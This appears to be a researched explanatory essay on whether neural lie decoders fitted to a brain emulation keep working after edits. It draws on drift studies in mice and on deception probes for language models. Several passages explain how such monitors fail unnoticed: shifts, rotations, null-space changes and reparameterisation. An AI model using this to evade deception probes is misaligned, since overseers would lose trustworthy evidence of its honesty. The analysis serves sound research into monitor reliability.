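# Whether neural decoders trained on an original mind still work after edits

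## What are neural decoders, brain emulations and edits?

A neural decoder is a rule for inferring something from recorded brain activity, such as which way a paralysed person wants to move a cursor, which picture someone is looking at, or whether a speaker is lying. Researchers build a decoder by recording activity on many occasions when they already know the right answer, then using a fitting procedure to find the pattern that goes with each answer. The rule therefore holds for the brain that supplied the examples, in the state it was in at the time. If the brain later changes, the decoder will still produce answers, but they may be wrong.

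A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Whoever controlled it could edit it, which here means deliberately changing its parameters, wiring or learning rules. The question is whether a decoder fitted before an edit still works afterwards, and whether anyone would notice if it didn't.

### Emulation, and how far it has got

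*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a system that matches the original's outputs by any means, and an emulation as one that matches them by running the same internal causal process, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

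The condition matters for decoders because a decoder works on internal activity, and a simulation's internal activity need not resemble the person's at all. Press labels are not much help in identifying simulations. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, which sounds like a simulation in the sense above.

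Nobody has emulated a human brain. The best-known recent models are of the fruit fly, and when the startup Eon Systems gave one of them a simulated body in March 2026, parts of the press talked of uploaded consciousness. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says bluntly that nobody has uploaded even a fly. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the underlying brain model's wiring and the number of contacts between cells come from measurement. Its thresholds and time constants are the same for every neuron, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

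In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guesses that the first human brain emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many individuals' data and without any particular person's personality. If he is right, there may be no living person to fit a decoder to first, so from here on "the original mind" means the emulation before the edit. Every claim about how a human emulation would behave, or how well a decoder would work on one, is an inference from other systems.

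### How to build a lie decoder

Suppose researchers have an emulated person and want to know when that person is lying. They ask 400 questions to which both sides know the answers, and tell the person to answer half truthfully and lie on the rest. For each answer, they record the brain's activity as a vector **x**, a list with one number per neuron, such as how many times that neuron fired in the half second before the person spoke. This is the hard step in a living brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-spike resolution. In an emulation, the numbers would already be in the computer's memory.

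Each vector gets a label, the known correct answer for that example ("lie" or "true"). A fitting procedure then chooses one weight for each neuron, which together make up a second vector **w**, and a single extra number *b*, the offset. For any new answer the decoder computes a score:

*s* = **w**·**x** + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The aim is for lies to score high and true statements low. The crudest method subtracts the average vector for true statements from the average vector for lies and uses the result as **w**. Logistic regression is more common. It treats 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) as the probability of a lie and searches for the **w** and *b* that make the actual labels as probable as possible. Either way, **w** defines a direction in the space of all possible activity patterns, called the decoding direction, and the score measures how far along it a given pattern is.

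Suppose a decoder reads three neurons, with weights of 0.5, −0.25 and 0 and an offset of −2. If the neurons fire 12, 4 and 9 times before an answer, the score is 0.5 × 12 − 0.25 × 4 + 0 × 9 − 2 = 3. The decoder flags the answer as a lie if the score is above a threshold, which a person has to choose. With a threshold of 2.5, it flags this answer.

This set-up has a weakness from the start, because its labels mark lies told on instruction by people with nothing to gain or hide. The pattern the procedure finds may reflect the effort of inventing an answer, or following an odd request, as much as deceit.

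### Counting its mistakes

The experimenters test the decoder on answers they left out of the fitting. Suppose these are three lies, which score 4, 3 and 1, and three true statements, which score 2, 0 and −1. At a threshold of 2.5, the decoder flags two of the lies and none of the true statements. Its true-positive rate (the share of lies that it flags) is 67 per cent, and its false-positive rate (the share of true statements that it flags) is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch the third lie but also flag one true statement.

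Lies are presumably rare, so false alarms are a bigger problem than the false-positive rate alone suggests. If a person makes 10,000 statements and 10 are lies, a better decoder, with a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, will raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

A third measure, the AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen true statement. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes.) The six test answers form nine pairs of a lie and a truth. The lie scores higher in eight of them, and the exception is the pair where the lie scores 1 and the truth scores 2. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect decoder would get 1.

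This makes AUC useful for comparing decoders, but it can mislead when used to judge one already in use. Suppose a change in the brain adds 3 to every score. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.89. But the true statements now score 5, 3 and 2, and two of the three set off the alarm at the old threshold.

### What the decoder is a decoder of

Suppose also that, through carelessness, most of the instructed lies were about money and most of the true statements were about the weather. The decoder might pass its test well by tracking only the topic of the question. The topic is an input property, a fact about what the person perceives, while lying is a property of the mind, a fact about the perceiver. "The safe is empty" is a lie or an honest statement depending on what the speaker believes about the safe. Similarly, "this request is harmful" describes the input, while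 "this person disapproves of harm" describes the mind. Someone who had stopped disapproving could presumably still tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

In practice, the difference affects where the labels come from. An experimenter can label an input property just by looking at the question, but has to know something about the mind already to label a property of the mind. The experimenter can get that knowledge by giving the person instructions, as long as the person follows them.

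### Kinds of edit

The mildest edit is probably a change in numerical precision. Schons identifies moving data in and out of memory as the main computing bottleneck, ahead of calculating speed, and estimates that even a simple model of a human brain would need 20,000 graphics processors. An operator would therefore have good reason to store each number with fewer digits, which shifts every parameter slightly and in no particular direction.

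Other edits are local. An operator might change the strength of a few synapses to repair a fault or weaken a particular memory, and leave the rest unchanged.

A change of global gain, by contrast, multiplies the strength of a great many connections by one common factor, roughly as a drug might if it made neurons all over the brain more excitable. In the fly model, this can be done by changing a single constant. Mineault explains that the model's makers took the relative strengths of all the connections from the wiring map and multiplied them by this constant, which they set by trial and error. Schons lists mental health research among the uses of emulation, so people could end up making this kind of edit quite often.

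Adding or removing neurons changes the length of **x**. The decoder has no weights for neurons added after it was fitted, and removed neurons contribute nothing to the sum, whatever their weights were.

Further training keeps the same parts but changes very many connections together to improve performance at some task. The total change might be no larger than the change from rounding. But rounding errors point in many different directions and may largely cancel in a weighted sum, while there is no reason to expect the changes from training to cancel, because they all serve to improve performance at the same task.

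Edits can also change the plasticity rules, which govern how synapses strengthen or weaken with use. At first, the emulation keeps the same connections, activity and scores. The difference builds up as the emulation learns, so a decoder could pass every check right after the edit and fail months later. Researchers have little experience of this from current models. Schons argues that any viable emulation must include plasticity, hormones and other modulatory systems, and certain non-neuronal cells, and he finds no existing model with all the components on his list.

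### Why an edited emulation would need a decoder

Some people are interested in emulation because they worry about artificial intelligence. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, presents emulation as a possible route to software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". On this view, nobody knows how to write human values into a machine from scratch, but a copy of a human being would already have them. This looks weak as a safety plan. Emulations will probably arrive after AI systems that match people at most intellectual work, and they would cost far more to run. Some people are untrustworthy, and even a decent person might not stay decent in circumstances that no human has ever faced. Small biochemical changes, such as those caused by a sedative or a few nights without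 sleep, alter judgement and temper, so small errors in an emulation could do the same. Schons took up the subject hoping to make AI safer, but writes that he is now less certain it will, given the speed of AI development. Foresight Institute also notes that earlier discussions of emulation reached no consensus on whether the neuroscience might speed up AI without making it safer.

Any reason to trust an emulation because it is human becomes weaker after a change that no human brain has ever undergone, and the edits with the most obvious appeal (faster learning, a better memory, more neurons) are also the drastic ones. It is also weaker if the builders lacked measurements of some part of the original and used machine learning to fill it in, because that part may work well without working as the human part did. Anyone responsible for such a mind would want evidence about its honesty and values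 that does not depend on its human origin or its own word. A lie decoder seems to provide such evidence, but the experimenters fitted it to the mind before the edit, when instructed lies and known truths were easy to obtain, so its reliability afterwards needs a separate argument.

### Where the evidence has to come from

With no emulation to test, the argument has to lean on systems that do exist and that change while someone is decoding them.

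Living brains are the closest match to brain emulations. Their neural codes change on their own, which neuroscientists call representational drift, and also through learning and injury. Studying them can show how much a real nervous system can change before a fixed decoder (one whose weights and threshold stay the same) stops working. But experimenters see only a small sample of the neurons, and most of the changes aren't designed. A stroke is a poor model of a carefully chosen edit, and drift leaves behaviour roughly the same, while many edits would aim to change it.

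Brain-computer interfaces, which let people move a cursor or a robotic arm by neural activity alone, add practical experience with human users, since their makers have to recalibrate the decoders to keep them working. These decoders usually read an intended movement, which is easy to label because the user was trying to reach the target on the screen. Lies and values have no such target, so success in recalibrating a cursor decoder doesn't automatically carry over to decoders that read them.

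Language models are the only one of the three in which people routinely make deliberate changes to the whole system and can record every internal number before and after. Researchers also train linear decoders on them, called probes, including probes for deception, and can check whether these still work after the model's weights change. This makes language models the closest available match for studying edits. But they have no spiking neurons or hormones, and their weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so studying them reveals little about edits to the rules of plasticity. It is also unclear whether a language model holds beliefs and values the way a person does, and results about deception probes apply to human lying only to the extent that it does.

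## In what ways does a fixed decoder fail when the neural code changes?

A linear decoder reduces the activity of thousands of neurons to a single score, so a great deal can change in a brain without changing the score. The three-neuron decoder described earlier has weights of 0.5, −0.25 and 0 and an offset of −2, and its score was 3 when the neurons fired 12, 4 and 9 times. If they fire 13, 6 and 59 times before the same answer after an edit, the score is still 3. The third neuron's 50 extra spikes have no effect because its weight is zero, and the changes in the other two cancel out (0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0).

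A decoder's null space is the set of directions in which neural activity can move without changing the decoder's score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026), a mathematical study of decoders for language models, calls it the "probe-invisible subspace". With *n* neurons, a linear decoder measures activity along one direction, so its null space has the other *n* − 1 dimensions. Even a large change in activity leaves the score the same if it stays within the null space.

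Most changes will also have some component along the decoding direction, and its size depends heavily on whether the effects of changes in different neurons add up or cancel. Suppose a decoder reads 10,000 neurons, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an edit moves every neuron's activity up or down by 0.1. If the ups and downs are random, their effects mostly cancel and the decoder's score typically shifts by about 0.1. If each change has the same sign as that neuron's weight, the score shifts by 10. These two extremes explain the earlier contrast between rounding errors and further training.

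### A worked example

Suppose that honest answers give scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. Lies have a mean of 3 and the same spread. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33 (2.326 before rounding), so that 1 per cent of honest answers raise an alarm. The general formulas are:

False-positive rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*ₕ)/*σ*ₕ)

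True-positive rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*ₗ)/*σ*ₗ)

AUC = Φ((*μ*ₗ − *μ*ₕ)/√(*σ*ₕ² + *σ*ₗ²))

Here *T* is the threshold, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and spread of the scores for honest answers (h) and lies (l), and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The third formula works because the AUC is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, and the difference between their scores is also normally distributed. Before any edit, the decoder detects about 75 per cent of lies and has an AUC of Φ(3/√2), or 0.983.

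The table gives illustrative results for various changes, not measurements from a brain or a language model. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, especially in the tails, where thresholds usually are.

| Change | AUC | Honest answers flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or movement within the null space | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| All scores shift by −1.3 | 0.983 | 0.01% | 27% |
| All scores shift by +1.3 | 0.983 | 15% | 98% |
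| All scores halve | 0.983 | almost none | 5% |
| All scores grow by half | 0.983 | 6% | 93% |
| Spread grows by half, means stay put | 0.921 | 6% | 67% |
| Signal rotates by 30° | 0.967 | 1% | 61% |
| Signal rotates by 60° | 0.856 | 1% | 20% |
| Signal disappears | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| Signal reverses | 0.017 | 1% | almost none |

### Shifts and changes of gain

An edit that raised the resting activity of some neurons with positive weights might add the same amount to every score, which would leave the AUC unchanged but put the threshold in the wrong place. After a shift of −1.3, the decoder misses nearly three-quarters of lies, but an operator might think it had improved because false alarms almost vanish. A shift of +1.3 raises the number of false alarms from 100 to about 1,500 for someone who makes 10,000 statements, 10 of them lies. Both kinds of failure occur in language models. *Operating-Point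 Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports false-positive rates that rose fifteenfold or fell to about a twentieth with hardly any change in AUC.

If a change of gain multiplies every score, as in the table, the AUC again stays the same, but halving the scores leaves only 5 per cent of lies above the threshold. Usually, though, an edit to the brain multiplies the weighted sum **w**·**x** and leaves the offset *b* unchanged. Suppose the weighted sum averages 10 for honest answers and 13 for lies, and the offset is −10. A 10 per cent increase in gain raises these sums to 11 and 14.3, which raises the mean scores to 1 and 4.3 and the spread to 1.1. The decoder now flags 11 per cent of honest answers. This is a simplification, because neurons excite and inhibit one another, so stronger synapses wouldn't multiply all activity by the same factor. Still,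 it suggests that even a mild global edit could make a threshold useless.

An edit may also make activity noisier without strengthening the signal. This lowers the AUC, and no threshold can fully restore the decoder's performance. If the spread grows by half and the threshold is raised until the decoder flags only 1 per cent of honest answers, it catches 37 per cent of lies. After a shift or a pure change of gain, resetting the threshold by the same rule would bring back the original 75 per cent.

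### Rotation, loss and reversal

The signal is the vector from the average activity for honest answers to the average activity for lies. In the example it starts out pointing along the decoding direction. If an edit turns it through an angle *θ*, only a share cos *θ* of its length still lies along that direction, as Tsatsos (2026) explains in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. With equal noise in all directions and the average honest activity fixed, the mean score for lies drops from 3 to 2.6 after a rotation of 30 degrees, and to 1.5 after 60. An AUC of 0.856 might still look respectable after the larger rotation, but the decoder would catch only 20 per cent of lies. (The rotations that Tsatsos measured in retrained language models were between 17 and 35 degrees, with little change in AUC.)

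The earlier result depends on average honest activity staying fixed. If an edit rotates the whole pattern of activity, honest scores will move too. Suppose the weighted sum averages 10 for honest answers, and the average activity behind it lies along the decoding direction. Rotating all the activity by 30 degrees lowers the mean score for lies to 1.26, and the decoder catches 14 per cent of them, compared with 61 per cent when average honest activity stays fixed.

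The signal can also weaken or disappear, for instance if the edit removes the neurons that carried it. At half strength, the AUC and both error rates are the same as after a 60-degree rotation, because cos 60° is one half, so nobody could tell the two apart from the scores. But after a rotation the full signal is still present in the activity, so a refit decoder could return to an AUC of 0.983, whereas after a loss there may be no signal left to decode. Resetting the threshold helps little in either case. Shire and Kim cite an experiment by Varshney on constructed scores, in which a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift but less than half of that lost to a weaker signal.

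Once the rotation exceeds 90 degrees, lies score lower than honest answers. This could happen if the decoder had learned to detect the mental effort of lying, and the edit left a person who lied easily and found telling the truth hard. A complete reversal would give an AUC of 0.017, which is as informative as 0.983 if the user knows to flip the sign, but discovering this requires some labelled lies. In the example, honest scores keep the same mean and spread after a rotation, loss or reversal, so the number of false alarms would not reveal the change.

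A decoder can also fail when nothing about the mind has changed. If an operator reorders the neurons in the emulation's files and moves all their connections with them, the emulated person thinks and behaves exactly as before. But the decoder now multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight meant for a different neuron. Lee and Kondor prove a more general result for language models. If two models give identical output scores on every input, then under certain technical conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map (some combination of stretching, rotating, reflecting, shearing and shifting). Such a map can always be undone, so it can't truly destroy the signal, but it can cause any of the other failures in the table. So a failed decoder is not in itself evidence of a changed mind, at least where an argument like theirs applies.

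### When some directions are noisier than others

In real activity the noise is seldom equal in all directions. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give formulas that allow for this, provided that the scores for each class follow a normal distribution:

SNR(**w**) = **w**·**δ** / √(**w**ᵀ**Σw**)

AUC = Φ(SNR(**w**)/√2)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, **δ** is the signal, and **Σ** is the covariance matrix. The matrix is a table of how much each neuron varies, and how much each pair varies together, among answers of the same kind. The top of the fraction is the difference in mean score between lies and honest answers, and the bottom is the spread of the scores.

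The angle between two decoders can therefore be very misleading about how differently they perform. Suppose the signal has a length of 3 and lies along a direction where the noise has a spread of 1, while the noise at right angles to it has a spread of 10. A decoder aimed along the signal has an AUC of 0.983. Tilting it by only 11 degrees towards the noisy direction lowers the AUC to 0.83. Suppose instead that the second direction has a noise spread of only 0.1, and an edit adds a signal of 0.1 there. The signal turns by 2 degrees, but the best decoder turns by 73 degrees, because even a small signal is informative where there is so little noise. The new decoder's AUC is only 0.987, and the old decoder's is still 0.983. Someone who compared their weights might wrongly conclude that the old decoder had failed.

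Ying and colleagues found much the same problem when they trained probes on one set of texts and tested them on another. In one group of tasks, the ordinary angle between two probes explained only 6 per cent of the variation in AUC. A version of the angle that accounts for the covariance explained at least 93 per cent in every condition they tried. But calculating it requires labelled data from the new setting, and anyone with that data could test the decoder directly.

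### Decoders that agree today and disagree tomorrow

The same data will often support many decoders. Suppose neurons A and B always respond identically, and each neuron's response, measured from its average for honest answers, matches the scores in the worked example. A decoder could use A alone, B alone, the average of the two, 2A − B, or 2B − A. All five give the same score for every answer, so no test on the original mind could distinguish them.

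An edit then stops B from responding, so B stays at its average for honest answers. The decoder using A alone is unaffected, and the one using B alone never raises another alarm. The average of A and B now gives half its old score and catches 5 per cent of lies. The decoder 2A − B gives double its old score and flags 12 per cent of honest answers, while the score from 2B − A changes sign. Many fitting procedures penalise large weights and would therefore produce the average, which at least avoids the change of sign.

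In living brains, the neurons most useful to a decoder can change over time. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings of hundreds of neurons in mice running a virtual maze they had already learned. On any one day, about ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode the mouse's position, speed or heading well, but the best neurons kept changing. In every mouse, no more than 1 per cent of cells were consistently among the most informative tenth. A decoder built on one day's best neurons would therefore soon depend on cells that were no longer very informative.

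Recording more neurons doesn't guarantee that a fixed decoder will keep working. The extra neurons may include some that stay reliable, or let the decoder rely so little on each neuron that losing a few hardly matters. But they also add more ways to fit one day's data equally well, and there is no way to tell from that day's data which fits will last. When Rule and colleagues fitted a single decoder to several days at once, it did slightly worse on each day than a decoder fitted to that day alone, but it worked across all of them. It also did better than the same kind of decoder on simulated data with random drift, so redundancy among the neurons can't fully explain the result, and the drift itself must have been favourable to some extent.

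They found that drift ran mainly along directions in which activity already varied from one trial to the next. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment, drift's alignment with this noise averaged 0.36, against 0.15 with the directions that carried information about the mouse's position. A well-fitted decoder gives noisy directions little weight, so much of the drift would hardly affect it, though drift still aligned with the position directions more than chance would produce. There is no reason to expect an edit to follow the same pattern. It might change the directions that stayed steady for months in the unedited brain, and a decoder fitted across many days would then have no particular advantage.

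### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

An operator edits parameters, such as the strengths of synapses, and the decoder reads the activity that results. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, showed how loosely the two can be connected. They modelled the circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part motor pattern in the lobster's stomach, using three neurons and seven synapses. They tried every combination of five or six strengths for each synapse and five or six versions of each neuron, a total of 20,250,000 circuits. Of these, 452,516 (2.2 per cent) produced a rhythm with all 15 measured features in the range found in 99 real lobsters. Some had nearly identical rhythms even though they differed at least threefold in every conductance compared. (A conductance is a measure of how easily current flows through a channel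 or synapse.)

But almost 98 per cent of the circuits lacked a normal rhythm, and some parameters mattered far more than others. In the successful circuits, six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested, up to 100 nanosiemens, but the seventh exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of cases. Strengthening this one synapse could therefore ruin a rhythm that would survive much larger changes elsewhere, if other parameters compensated. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) also finds that a model of this circuit tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels.

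It is less certain that real animals differ as much as the successful models do. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question this in *Models wagging the dog*, based on their own experiments and models. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports two- to sixfold variation between real animals in many of the important parameters. She adds that crabs' rhythms all cope well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity, and that the hidden differences emerge only when conditions are extreme enough to make the rhythms collapse. Two versions of an emulation might likewise give the same answers to every ordinary question but behave differently under stress.

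In the lobster circuit, the behaviour the researchers compared was the activity of the neurons, so a decoder that read those neurons would probably keep working after any change that preserved the rhythm. But a whole brain has far more internal activity than its behaviour shows, so an edit could preserve the behaviour while changing the activity the decoder relies on.

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, put numbers on the difference between important and unimportant changes. They took 17 published models of biological processes such as daily rhythms and metabolism, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters each, and calculated how much the models' internal quantities changed over time when the parameters varied. Near the original values, the change in behaviour is roughly

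½(*λ*₁*d*₁² + *λ*₂*d*₂² + … + *λ*ₙ*d*ₙ²)

where each *d* is the distance moved along one particular combination of parameters, in proportional terms, and each *λ* is the model's sensitivity to it. They call the most sensitive combinations stiff and the least sensitive sloppy. In all but one model the sensitivities spanned a factor of more than a million. Because the distances are squared, a step along the sloppiest combination must be over 1,000 times as long as one along the stiffest to have the same effect. The stiff combinations also tended to mix many parameters, so an operator couldn't avoid them just by leaving a few important synapses alone. None of the 17 was a model of a brain, and the formula holds only for small changes, but it would be surprising if a human emulation were equally sensitive to everything.

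Even an edit along a stiff combination needn't affect a given decoder. For a small edit, the change in the score for a particular answer is approximately **w**·(**J**Δ**θ**), where Δ**θ** is the list of parameter changes and the matrix **J** records how strongly each neuron's activity depends on each parameter. An edit could change the activity greatly and still leave the score unchanged if the change in activity fell in the decoder's null space, while a much smaller edit could change the score a lot. The number of altered synapses, or the total amount they changed, is therefore a poor guide to an edit's effect on the decoder. Running the same questions through the emulation before and after the edit would be more informative, because it measures the change in the scores directly. But to tell a harmless change from a loss of signal, the operator would still need to know which answers were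 lies.

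## Do brains that change on their own break fixed decoders?

Representational drift can put a decoder out of date without anyone editing the brain. Researchers have seen it in several parts of the mouse brain over days and weeks, while the animals kept performing a familiar task just as well. This makes drift a natural test of how well a fixed decoder works as a brain gradually changes. An emulation that could learn might drift too.

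Drift was hard to see with electrodes, which seldom stay beside the same cell for long. Calcium imaging made it much easier. Researchers get neurons to produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. They can then use a microscope to find the same cells day after day by their position and shape.

Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, mounted small microscopes on mice that ran back and forth along a familiar 84-centimetre track. They recorded ten sessions over 45 days from CA1, a part of the hippocampus. Many CA1 neurons are place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in one particular spot, called the cell's place field. About 20 per cent of the cells had a place field in each session, but they were not always the same cells. The overlap between the place cells of two sessions was about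 25 per cent when the sessions were five days apart and 15 per cent when they were 30 days apart. Cells that had a field in both sessions usually had it in about the same spot, with a median shift of 3.5 centimetres compared with a typical field width of 24 centimetres.

### Testing old decoders on later days

Ziv and colleagues fitted decoders to one day's activity and used them to estimate the mouse's position on other days. Even after 30 days, the median error was only about 7 to 13 centimetres. But in the comparisons the paper illustrates, the decoder used only cells that had place fields on both days. An experimenter can't pick out those cells without knowing where the mouse was on the later day. The selection also removes the cells that had dropped out, which accounted for most of the drift. So the result shows that the surviving cells could still be decoded in the old way, but not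 how well an untouched decoder would have done.

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, did a more direct test. Their mice ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The walls at the start were black or white, and the mouse had to remember the colour to know whether to turn left or right for a reward. The researchers imaged the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps turn what an animal sees into what it does, almost every day for about a month, while the mice performed almost perfectly. The task depended on this area, since suppressing it in other mice cut the share of correct turns from about 85 per cent to just above chance.

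On a given day, 29 per cent of active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial better than chance. Only about 2 per cent of these did so on every day the researchers could identify them. A decoder fitted on one day got steadily worse on later days but stayed above chance over the intervals tested. It did better with 100 neurons than with 30.

Driscoll and colleagues attribute the decoder's partial success to how individual cells changed. Many gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, but only 4.7 per cent switched to preferring the opposite kind. A cell that has lost its preference adds nothing useful to the decoder's score, whereas one that has switched pushes the score the wrong way.

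A decoder can stay above chance and still miss most lies, though. Suppose a lie decoder relies equally on 100 neurons, and after some weeks 65 have lost their preference and 5 have switched. The remaining 30 still add to the signal and the 5 subtract from it, which leaves a quarter of its original strength. If the noise stays the same, the AUC of the decoder from the earlier worked example falls to 0.70. At its old threshold, it catches about 6 per cent of lies, compared with 75 per cent at the start.

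As a remedy, Driscoll and colleagues tried building the decoder from the most stable neurons, in groups of 20. These cells distinguished the trials well during the final turn, and kept doing so for weeks, but they carried little information for most of the trial. Over gaps of up to a week, a decoder using the least stable cells did better for most of the maze.

### How much correction a decoder needs

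Rule and colleagues used the same recordings to work out how much a decoder's weights must change to stay accurate as neural activity changes. Their linear decoders estimated the mouse's position, speed and heading instead of its choice between left and right. When tested on the day it was fitted, the position decoder was off by an average of 47 centimetres in a 4.5-metre maze, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. The average error was 9.6 centimetres per second for speed and 14 degrees for heading.

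These decoders did worse on other days, and the error grew with the number of days between training and testing. As the previous section described, a decoder fitted to several days at once held up better, but the fitting used excerpts from every day in the series, over periods of 7 to 15 days. It therefore showed that a single set of weights could work reasonably well throughout, but not that an operator could have found those weights on the first day, without data from later days.

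To measure the correction needed, the researchers gave each day its own weights and penalised changes from one day to the next. In the notation used earlier, with *y* for the mouse's true position, speed or heading, the fitting procedure minimised

(1 − *p*) Σ(*y* − **w**_d·**x**)² + *p* Σ‖**w**_d+1 − **w**_d‖²

where **w**_d is the set of weights for day *d*, the first sum runs over all moments on all days, and the second runs over pairs of consecutive sessions. When *p* is 0, each day gets the weights that suit it best. As *p* approaches 1, the weights can hardly change, and the result is a single decoder for all the days. Between these extremes, weight changes of about 12 to 25 per cent per session were enough to match decoders fitted afresh each day.

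That calculation also used every day's data at once, so Rule and colleagues tried a simple learning rule that works through the recordings in order. At each moment it compares the decoder's estimate with the truth and adjusts every weight slightly:

change in *w*ᵢ = *η* × error × *x*ᵢ

The learning rate *η* was 0.0004, so if the estimate is 0.5 too low and a neuron's activity is 1, that neuron's weight rises by 0.0002. These steps changed the weights by about 10 per cent a day and kept the decoder about as accurate as the one fitted to all the days. On simulated data with random drift, the same rule needed changes of 93 per cent a day to do as well, and when held to 10 per cent it did worse than guessing. Real drift was evidently much easier to follow. In three of the four mice, Rule and colleagues could reproduce the performance of a single multi-day decoder by confining the simulated drift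 to 14 to 26 directions in activity space, about a fifth of the total.

Decoders needed smaller corrections when they read from larger populations of neurons. When the researchers pooled 1,238 neurons from different mice, the required change fell below 4 per cent a day. But they conclude that drift would eventually ruin any decoder whose weights never changed.

The learning rule also needs the right answer at every step. In the maze, the computer running the virtual world always has the mouse's position. A lie decoder would need a regular supply of statements already known to be true or false. Rule and colleagues suggest that the brain might have internal error signals, such as a mismatch between the activity of two areas, that would let one area keep adjusting to another. If so, a brain could keep working well while an outside decoder, which gets none of those corrections, became less and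 less accurate.

### What survives when the neurons change

The relations between activity patterns seem to last longer than the patterns themselves. In *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022) familiarised five mice with two enclosures of different shapes, then recorded from CA1 once a day for 32 days in those enclosures and four intermediate shapes. Their decoder used six consecutive sessions, one for each shape, as a reference set and matched any other session to the one of the six with the most similar activity. It still identified the enclosure well, with no significant decline, when 19 or more days separated the reference set from the session tested. Unlike the test in Ziv and colleagues' illustrations, the decoder also worked when the researchers counted missing or silent cells as zeros instead of leaving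 them out.

The closest match got weaker over time, but the method only has to find which of six references matches best. Suppose the correct reference initially has a correlation of 0.6 with the new session, and the best wrong one 0.4. If drift lowers these to 0.2 and 0.1, the method still picks the right enclosure, but a rule that required a correlation of at least 0.5 would then reject every reference. A lie decoder with a fixed threshold is closer to that rule, so the success of Keinath and colleagues doesn't transfer to it directly.

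They explain the result by the direction of drift. When they reduced the data to two dimensions, the change over time was nearly at right angles to the direction that separated the enclosures, at 85 to 100 degrees in the five mice. But a two-dimensional summary can distort angles, so this doesn't prove that the drift would leave a particular linear decoder's score unchanged.

A larger experiment suggests that drift can be mostly a rotation. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, a 2026 preprint by Peters, Hope and colleagues, reports recordings of more than 110,000 neurons in four areas of the cortex, made over 47 days as six mice walked around a figure-of-eight maze. The correlation between sessions in the activity at a given place in the maze fell from 0.47 for consecutive sessions to 0.12 for the sessions furthest apart. The decline was exponential, with a time constant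 of 9.5 sessions, or about 33 days, and showed no sign of levelling off.

But places that produced similar activity in one session also did so in the others. Peters and colleagues tabulated the similarity between every pair of places for each session, and the tables had an average correlation of 0.957 across sessions. They then looked for the rotation, with reflection allowed, that best aligned one session's activity with another's. This alignment raised the average correlation between sessions from 0.334 to 0.979. The same procedure reached 0.497 on shuffled data, so the flexibility of the fitting accounts for some of the improvement, but less than half.

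Peters and colleagues didn't test a decoder in these analyses. If drift is mostly rotation, a fixed decoder would eventually fail, but refitting it could recover the signal, as in the earlier worked example. Their alignment depended on knowing which activity belonged to which place, so it doesn't show that anyone could correct for the rotation without labels.

Motor cortex also shows shared structure. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* compares recordings from three monkeys trained to reach for eight targets. The analysis reduces each recording to its ten main patterns of joint activity, then uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of signals most correlated. The aligned signals are similar across animals, but the animals' neurons don't correspond one to one, so a decoder trained on one monkey can't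 be applied directly to another. The alignment also works only if both animals make the same movements.

Individual movement-related cells can be stable as well. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* measured the average movement around each spike for neurons in motor cortex and the striatum, a deeper area involved in movement. For a given cell, this average stayed stable over at least 20 days when the animal was doing the same sort of thing, but it differed substantially between eating, exploring and repetitive behaviour. A lie decoder fitted in formal interviews might therefore fail in ordinary conversation, even if no time has passed between them.

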